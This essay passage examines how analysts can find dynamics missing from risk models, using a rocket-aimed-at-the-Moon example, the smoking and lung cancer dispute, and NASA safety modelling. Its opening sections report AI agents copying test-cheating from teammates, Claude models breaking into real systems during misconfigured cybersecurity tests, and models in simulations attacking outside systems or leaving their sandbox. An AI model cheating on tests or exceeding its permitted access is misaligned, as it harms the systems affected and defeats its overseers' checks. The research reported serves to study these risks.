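A rough calculation shows that the solitary test could badly underestimate cheating in a group. If 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating and decide independently, there is a 69% chance that at least one will cheat in the first round. If the others then see that cheating labelled as accepted and respond as Vaid's teams did, an average of about two thirds of the agents will cheat in the second round, compared with the 7% expected from the solitary test.

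Testing agents alone also leaves out the protection an honest teammate can provide by speaking up. When the record didn't label the cheat, a warning in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. Warnings did much less when the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents cheated despite them. Rejecting cheats wasn't a reliable safeguard either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

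Vaid added the missing dynamic and ran the test again, which leaves little doubt that the dynamic mattered in these experiments. The size of the effect outside the laboratory is less certain, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect also depended heavily on the task. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

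### Tests that were not isolated

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had not anticipated this in its pre-release testing, and it said that building tests representative of how an AI will behave in use is an open research problem.

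One of the incidents took place in January 2026, a month after Murray and colleagues had estimated that entirely new kinds of attack were probably a small part of the coming year's risk. Four accidents during tests don't show that the researchers misjudged the size of that risk, but attacks by AI agents were no longer only hypothetical.

### What experiments on current models can reach

These results weaken one side of the dilemma that Kovarik and colleagues describe. Developers have kept building more powerful AI for their own reasons, and researchers can now look for small versions of the premises in it. Vaid's cheating agents satisfied a faulty measure at the expense of what people wanted, which is close to what one would expect from A1. Evidence on A4 comes from simulated tasks, built by Anthropic, that tempted models to attack systems outside the exercise or to leave the closed environment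 they were running in. In a simulation based on one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. On this evidence, the behaviour does not simply get worse with each new model.

The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for the real world. Such a test may leave out the important question of how a model behaves when it believes the consequences are real.

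None of these experiments tests A3, the step from disruption to extinction, and none comes near unlimited optimisation. A hypothesis about what happens in the limit could still be true after any number of good results from systems of limited power. The experiments can still change how likely the individual premises seem for the systems people are building, which may matter more for decisions in the next few years. But they also carry the danger that Kovarik and colleagues had in mind. The break-ins happened during tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model, and the models were running without their usual safeguards, as is standard for such tests.

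## How to check a model for a missing dynamic

An analyst who can't safely run a real test can still examine the model. Suppose Alice uses a model in which the Moon doesn't move to argue that her rocket, flying at 11 km/s, will hit it, and an analyst must decide whether to approve the launch. If Bob has already objected that the Moon moves, the analyst can check the model against the necessary conditions that Kovarik and colleagues draw from his argument and reject it at once. If nobody has objected, the analyst's job is harder because they have to find the missing dynamic themselves.

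### Why varying the inputs is not enough

Most analysts start with sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the result changes. Alice's model passes this test easily because its rocket hits at any speed.

Running a model more times can't reveal a dynamic it lacks. Let the real outcome be f(x, z), where x stands for the inputs the model has (the Moon's distance and the rocket's speed) and z for an input it lacks (the Moon's speed). Alice's model calculates f(x, 0) for every value of x, so the difference between f(x, z) and f(x, 0) never appears in the results.

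Extreme inputs sometimes reveal a missing dynamic. In Alice's model, a rocket travelling at walking pace still hits the Moon, although the real Moon would have gone round the Earth more than a hundred times before the rocket arrived. An analyst who knows that the Moon orbits about once a month will see that something is wrong. But that knowledge comes from outside the model, and someone without it would record another hit.

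In *The Case for Thoroughly Testing Complex System Dynamics Models*, Wakeland and Hoarfrost applied twelve kinds of test to an existing model of pressure inside the skull after a brain injury. They recorded how long different tests took and what they gained from each. The table shows five of the tests.

| Test | Hours | Benefit, as the testers judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis: change one input at a time | 37 | Moderate, with no changes to the model |
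| Extreme conditions: push each input to its limits | 9 | High |
| Behaviour anomaly: add abnormal conditions such as bleeding | 5 | High, with several changes to the model |
| Family member: try a larger or smaller patient | 2 | High |
| Boundary: review what the model leaves out | 2 | Moderate |

Sensitivity analysis took the most time and changed nothing. But this is one model, and Wakeland and Hoarfrost call their ratings subjective and their results exploratory. Their boundary check only reviewed choices the modellers had made earlier. They didn't add a missing process and rerun the model, which would have tested those choices.

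### The boundary test

System dynamics is a method of simulating how quantities build up, drain away and affect each other over time. Jay Forrester, who developed it at MIT, published a set of tests for such models with Peter Senge in 1980. *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* counts 17 tests in their paper. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, gives a version of the list in which three tests concern the model's boundary, the line between what it includes and what it doesn't. These tests check whether the model itself calculates the things that matter to the problem, whether adding structure to represent a plausible rival theory changes the model's behaviour, and whether it changes the model's recommendations. Sterman lists them separately from the tests that vary only the parameters.

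The analyst begins by sorting everything relevant into three groups. In *All Models Are Wrong* (2002), Sterman calls the result a model boundary chart. For Alice's model it might look like this:

| Worked out by the model | Fixed, or supplied by Alice | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| The rocket's position, its time of arrival | The rocket's speed and direction, the Moon's distance, the Moon's position | The Earth's gravity, the Earth's rotation, the Moon's gravity, engine failure |

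The analyst then lets the items in the last two columns vary one at a time, as they would in reality, while keeping the rest of the model unchanged.

| Item freed | What happens to a rocket at 11 km/s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | It arrives after 9.7 hours | hit |
| The Moon's position | The Moon has moved 35,700 km | miss |
| The Earth's rotation | A launch pad on the equator gives the rocket a sideways speed of 0.46 km/s, and it drifts about 16,000 km | miss |
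| The Earth's gravity, if the engine stops 200 km up | It coasts to the Moon in about two days | hit |
| The Earth's gravity, if 11 km/s is its speed at ground level | It slows to a stop about halfway and falls back | miss |

Applying the test reveals Bob's objection and two others he never made. Gravity hardly mattered to his argument, but Alice's claim that the rocket will hit depends heavily on it.

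Freeing one item at a time can mislead when two omissions work against each other. The Earth turns in roughly the direction the Moon travels, so the rocket drifts that way too. With both motions in the model, the miss shrinks to about 20,000 km. If the Earth turned a little more than twice as fast, the two effects would cancel and the rocket would hit the Moon, even though either motion alone would make it miss. After testing each change alone, the analyst should therefore test the largest ones together.

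Sterman's *All Models Are Wrong* describes a serious omission in William Nordhaus's 1992 model of the economy and the climate. In the model, 36% of carbon dioxide emissions never entered the atmosphere, and the rest left it at a constant rate, after 120 years on average. The model did not represent the places where this carbon went, so they could never fill up. Real oceans and plants absorb a smaller share as they take up more carbon, and they return some of it. Sterman reports that even a basic correction increased the modeled warming from a given amount of emissions, which weakened Nordhaus's case for low carbon taxes. Nordhaus's later model kept track of the carbon, though Sterman still thought it too optimistic.

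The case suggests checking a model by following every flow to its end and asking whether the source could run dry or the destination fill up. Alice's model has no such flows, so the equivalent check for her is to ask whether anything holds each fixed object still.

A model with a narrow boundary can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Sterman criticises economists who treat oil in the ground as unlimited, and geologists who calculate when it will run out without allowing for the new exploration and technology that high prices encourage. He wanted models to include both depletion and these effects of high prices, and pointed out that American oil production had fallen since 1970 despite great technical progress. But even a model that includes technology can't predict what engineers will invent. Hydraulic fracturing later reversed the decline, and output passed its 1970 peak in 2018.

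Sterman also writes that results are usually far more sensitive to the boundary than to the parameters. His two main examples, both from resource economics, show that this can happen in influential work, but not that it usually does, since he chose them as a critic. The test's main weakness is that people can only free items already on the list, so its success depends on how well they search for further causes.

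### Deciding whether a change matters

Every change to a model alters some number in its output, so the analyst needs a way to tell which changes matter. Mass and Senge, in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables*, suggest three possible standards: a change in the predicted values, a change in the pattern of behaviour (such as steady growth turning into a cycle), or a change in which policy looks best. Adding gravity to the model can lengthen Alice's trip from 9.7 hours to two days without changing the decision to launch, whereas adding the Moon's motion reverses that decision.

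Statistical significance is a poor substitute for any of these. Mass and Senge generated artificial data from a model of a growing firm in which customers order less when deliveries are slow. They then used a standard test to look for the effect of delivery delays. The test divides an estimate by its uncertainty, and analysts commonly require an absolute value of at least 2. With perfect data the result was −9.7, which clearly showed the effect. With random measurement errors of 10%, it was only −1.2, so an analyst might have dropped the effect as unimportant.

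They then deleted the effect of delays from the model and ran it again. The original firm had grown in bursts, with sharp falls in sales between them. Without the effect, the falls disappeared and sales kept growing after month 30. The data were too noisy to measure the effect, even though it was causing the falls that a manager would want to explain. The effect was certainly there, because the model that generated the data contained it.

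Mass used the same approach on a real controversy over the cause of short business cycles, which many economists attributed to swings in investment. When he held capital constant in his model of production and let employment vary, the model produced a cycle of about four years, close to the real one. When he let capital vary and held employment constant, the cycle lasted about eighteen years. This counts against investment as an essential cause of the short cycle, but only if the model isn't missing something else that drives that cycle.

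### Safety that wears away

Failure rates are among the easiest items to overlook. An analyst might add a 1% chance of engine failure to Alice's model and assume that is enough. But if her team falls behind, tired engineers may skip checks, and the chance of failure may rise. A 1% risk that grows by a tenth every month reaches almost 10% after two years.

Nancy Leveson's group at MIT built a model of this kind of change for NASA. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) draws on interviews with 44 NASA employees to simulate the development of new spacecraft. In the model, delays create pressure, which exhausts people, and they make mistakes that others have to correct, causing more delay. The work followed the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, which official inquiries had linked partly to pressure over budgets and schedules.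 In the group's earlier simulation of the shuttle programme, risk and the number of incidents under investigation rose together.

Enforcing the schedule very aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2% but greatly harmed safety. Giving safety work a higher priority made the system safer and cheaper, because good advice early in the design reduced rework. A model with fixed failure rates could not have produced either result, since it would have shown a tighter schedule saving time without harming safety.

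Dulac and colleagues offer these results as comparisons between policies, not as measured probabilities. The feedback loops are based largely on what employees said and how the modellers interpreted it. The spacecraft belonged to NASA's Constellation programme, which the government cancelled in 2010, so nobody could compare the simulated outcomes with real ones. The study is good evidence that a model can represent the erosion of safety, but weaker evidence of how fast safety erodes.

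### The break-even test

The boundary test requires the analyst to model each item, which may take months. A quicker check is to estimate how strong an omitted factor would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If the factor could not plausibly be that strong, the analyst can leave it out.

For Alice's rocket, the answer follows from the formula for a hit. The rocket misses if the Moon moves sideways faster than

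R × v / D = 1,737.5 × 11 / 384,400 ≈ 0.05 km/s,

or about 50 metres per second. The analyst doesn't need to know the Moon's real speed to use this figure. A Moon moving at 50 metres per second would cross half its own width during the 9.7-hour flight. Anyone who watches the Moon against the stars can see it cross its whole width in about an hour, so it is far over the limit.

The same figure applies to causes nobody has identified. A steady sideways speed of more than 50 metres per second will make the rocket miss a fixed Moon, whether it comes from the turning Earth, a leaking valve or a crooked engine. An aiming error of more than about a quarter of a degree would also make it miss. Because the margin is so small, Alice would need strong evidence for her claim even if she had never heard of the Moon's motion.

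A fault tree also has a break-even point. Suppose Alice will accept a failure risk of up to 5%, and her tree gives 1%. An independent cause of failure that the tree omits, with probability q, raises the total to 1 − 0.99 × (1 − q), which reaches 5% when q is about 4%. A 4% chance of some unlisted failure is plausible for a rocket that has never flown.

When the model is a simulation with no simple formula, the analyst can search for the threshold by running it repeatedly. In *Model laboratories*, Turner describes doing this for policies by varying the size and timing of an intervention until the system's behaviour changes. His example is a wildlife refuge that competes with farms for river water. The analyst can test an omitted factor the same way, by adding it at zero strength and increasing it until the conclusion fails.

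### Smoking and the missing gene

The best-known break-even argument comes from the dispute over smoking. By the 1950s, studies had found that cigarette smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene, rather than smoking, might cause the cancer and also make people want to smoke. Nobody had measured such a gene, so nobody could rule it out directly.

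In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues asked how common the gene would have to be. Suppose smoking does nothing, and the gene multiplies a person's risk by g. If a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers carry it, smokers will appear to have a higher risk by the ratio

[1 + p₁(g − 1)] / [1 + p₀(g − 1)].

This ratio stays below p₁/p₀ however large g becomes, so the gene would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to produce a ninefold difference. That would be impossible if one non-smoker in eight carried it, because more than 100% of smokers would need to have it. The gene would also have to multiply the risk of cancer by more than nine. No one knew of any inherited trait that came close, and later research confirmed that smoking causes lung cancer.

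In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding turned this reasoning into a single number, the E-value. It is the smallest strength that an unmeasured factor would need in its links with both the supposed cause and the outcome to explain away the whole association. If the factor's links have risk ratios a and b, they can together create an apparent risk ratio of at most ab/(a + b − 1). Setting a and b both equal to E, and this limit equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0. The solution, for an RR above 1, is

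E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For smoking, with an RR of 9, E is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. A hidden factor would have to be linked about that strongly to both smoking and cancer. One link could be weaker if the other were stronger. For example, a factor with a ratio of 12 for smoking would need a ratio of 33 for cancer.

The E-value applies to associations in data, so it doesn't suit Alice's rocket, where the figure of 50 metres per second serves the same purpose. With either number, the analyst still has to judge what is plausible. Cornfield could compare his figure with decades of medical knowledge, but an analyst of a new technology may have very little knowledge to use. Several modest factors can also combine to overturn a conclusion that none of them could overturn alone. And a break-even figure applies to a particular kind of factor, such as a steady push, so it may be of little use for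 a dynamic that starts small and feeds on itself, as when one agent's cheating leads others to cheat.

### Comparing different models

Another check is to see whether models built in different ways reach the same conclusion. The biologist Richard Levins recommended this in 1966 for questions about evolution, where every tractable model contains false simplifications. He argued that if several models simplify differently but agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

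In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to treating agreement among models as evidence that a result is true. If one of the models is known to be true, anything they all imply must also be true. But usually every model is false, and their agreement may only reflect a shared assumption, so models that omit the same dynamic can all agree on a wrong result.

Alice could easily produce this kind of agreement by adding the Earth's gravity to her model, then a third dimension, then relativistic corrections. Each version would still hold the Moon in place and, as long as the engine stops high enough, predict a hit. A model with a moving Moon would predict a miss, and the analyst would learn more from that disagreement than from all the earlier agreement.

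Suppose there is a 5% chance that all the available models share a fatal omission, and each model also has a 10% chance of being wrong for some reason of its own. The chance that every model is wrong is 14.5% with one model, 5.1% with three and 5.0% with ten. After the first few, adding models from the same family barely reduces the risk, and the analyst would do better to look for one that lacks the shared omission.

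Modellers can look for a missing dynamic by comparing the boundary charts of all the models and looking for items that none of them includes. Any conclusion the models agree on has not been tested against those items. One answer to Orzack and Sober is that modellers can seek separate evidence for the assumptions their models share. That is reasonable, but they have to notice those assumptions first, and people don't usually list one as basic as the Moon staying where it is among their findings.

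### Comparing the model with smaller events

Agreement with past data is necessary but proves little. Sterman calls historical fit a weak test because a modeller can always match a set of data as closely as desired. Turner adds that models that fit the past equally well can diverge after tiny changes in structure. A bad fit is more informative, especially if the analyst identifies the kind of error.

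Sterman recommends splitting the average squared error into three parts. With S for the simulated values and A for the actual ones,

mean squared error = (mean of S − mean of A)² + (s_S − s_A)² + 2(1 − r) s_S s_A,

where s_S and s_A are the standard deviations of the two series and r is the correlation between them. The first part is bias, a constant gap. The next measures whether one series varies more than the other, and the last whether they fail to move together from point to point. Random disturbances mostly produce the last kind of error. A large bias or a wrong trend suggests that something systematic is missing, although a harmless simplification can also cause it.

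In Sterman's model of energy and the American economy, simulated private investment was typically off by 11.7%, but 88% of the squared error came from point-to-point mismatches. The share of people in the workforce was off by only 2.5%, but 75% of that squared error was bias. An analyst looking for a missing dynamic should examine the workforce error more closely, even though it is smaller, because bias is systematic.

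For rare disasters there may be no record to fit, but there are often smaller, more common events of the same kind that can be used to test a model, provided they contain the dynamic in question. Alice can't launch a hundred Moon rockets, but she can shoot arrows at a barrel. An arrow flying at 50 metres per second takes one second to reach a barrel 50 metres away. If the barrel has a radius of 30 centimetres and is rolling sideways at 1.5 metres per second, an arrow aimed at its centre will miss. A morning of practice with rolling barrels would expose the flaw in her model, but with stationary barrels she would hit every time and become more confident in a false conclusion.

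Small events can show that a safety model is wrong long before a disaster does. Suppose a model implies that a valve sticks once in 1,000 engine tests, and that a launch fails only if several valves stick at once. In 200 tests, the analyst would expect 0.2 stuck valves. If four stick, the model is probably wrong, since the chance of four or more would be about one in 18,000 if it were right. The analyst should also count how often two valves stick in the same test. If that happens more often than it would if the valves failed independently, they probably share a cause that the model leaves out.

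Ale and Slater (2023), in *Complexity for complexity*, warn that organisations often misread such signals, treating a near miss as a success because nothing bad happened. They attribute the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 and the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 largely to designs that a single failure could defeat, and to the neglect of earlier failures that had done no harm. They also point out that a count of errors means little without the number of opportunities for error. For example, ten stuck valves are alarming in 200 tests but unremarkable in 10,000.

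This check misses dynamics that begin only at full scale. Alice could never have learned from arrows that the Earth's gravity can stop a rocket halfway to the Moon.

### The case against adding everything

After these checks, an analyst may want to add every doubtful item to the model permanently. Ale and Slater argue that this defeats the purpose. People build models because the real system is too complicated to understand, and a model gets harder to understand as it more closely resembles that system. They may eventually need a simpler model to explain the complicated one. A realistic model of a safe system will also rarely show a failure, because the real system rarely fails.

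Their example is the Dutch tax office, which used a self-learning program to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The program chose warning signs from a large set of personal data and learned to associate fraud with low-income single parents of colour. About 30,000 people wrongly lost their payments. The office had ignored a consultant's advice to monitor the program constantly. Ale and Slater think a simple statistical analysis, using variables the office chose, would have been better. The case shows what can happen when officials rely on a system they can't follow, but it is less relevant to adding a known physical process to a risk model, which an engineer can inspect. Their article is a perspective piece and doesn't measure how often complexity does harm.

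In many disasters, the danger was already known, and a more elaborate model would not have made people act on it. Cladding fires, for example, had happened elsewhere before the one at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people.

Adding a poorly known factor can make a forecast worse. Forrester held that leaving a factor out because nobody has measured it amounts to giving it a value of zero, probably the one value known to be wrong. Zero is indeed wrong, but a guess can be further off. Suppose some weak force pushes the rocket 100 km off course, and Alice's estimate of that push is typically wrong by 1,000 km. Leaving the push out adds 100 km of error to her forecast, while including her estimate typically adds about 1,000 km. Leaving out the Moon's motion, by contrast, adds 35,700 km of error, so even an estimate that was wrong by 1,000 km would be a huge improvement. An unbiased estimate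 improves the forecast, on average, only if its typical error is smaller than the effect. The Antarctic ice-cliff projections show the danger, since they jumped when modellers added a process using a rule based on only two glaciers.

Forrester's point still holds for the boundary test, where the analyst adds a factor only temporarily. The analyst can try a poorly understood factor at several strengths to learn whether it could change the conclusion.

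### When to stop

The checks could go on for ever, since every model omits almost everything. Parker's view that a model need only be adequate for its purpose suggests where to stop. The purpose here is a decision, so each item on the boundary chart can go one of three ways:

- If no plausible strength of the item would change the decision, the analyst leaves it out.
- If it could change the decision, and the analyst can estimate it with an error smaller than its effect, it goes into the model.
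- If it could change the decision but nobody can estimate it that well, it stays out of the main model, and the analyst reports the decision with and without it.

The check is finished when the analyst has accounted for every item on the list. If adding an item to the model reverses the conclusion, the analyst has to go through the list again, because different omissions now matter.

In Alice's case, the analyst first adds the Moon's motion, which is about 20 times the break-even value and turns the predicted hit into a miss. The analyst then checks whether anything else could turn the miss back into a hit. That would take a sideways speed of about 1 km/s in the right direction. The Earth's rotation supplies less than half of that, the Moon's gravity adds little, and the rocket can't steer. The Earth's gravity would only slow the rocket down and give the Moon more time to move away. None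 of these factors would change the result, so the analyst leaves them out. The final model has a moving Moon, a straight-line path and no gravity, and the analyst uses it to refuse permission to launch.

If the answer had still been a hit, the analyst would have had to keep checking, because gravity, the Earth's rotation and a faulty engine could each have caused a miss. Similarly, one omitted failure mode is enough to overturn a claim of safety, so such a claim usually needs more checking than a claim of danger. The rule also covers only what is on the chart. The chance that the chart is missing something belongs in the overall probability, where the analyst can allow for it without knowing what is missing.
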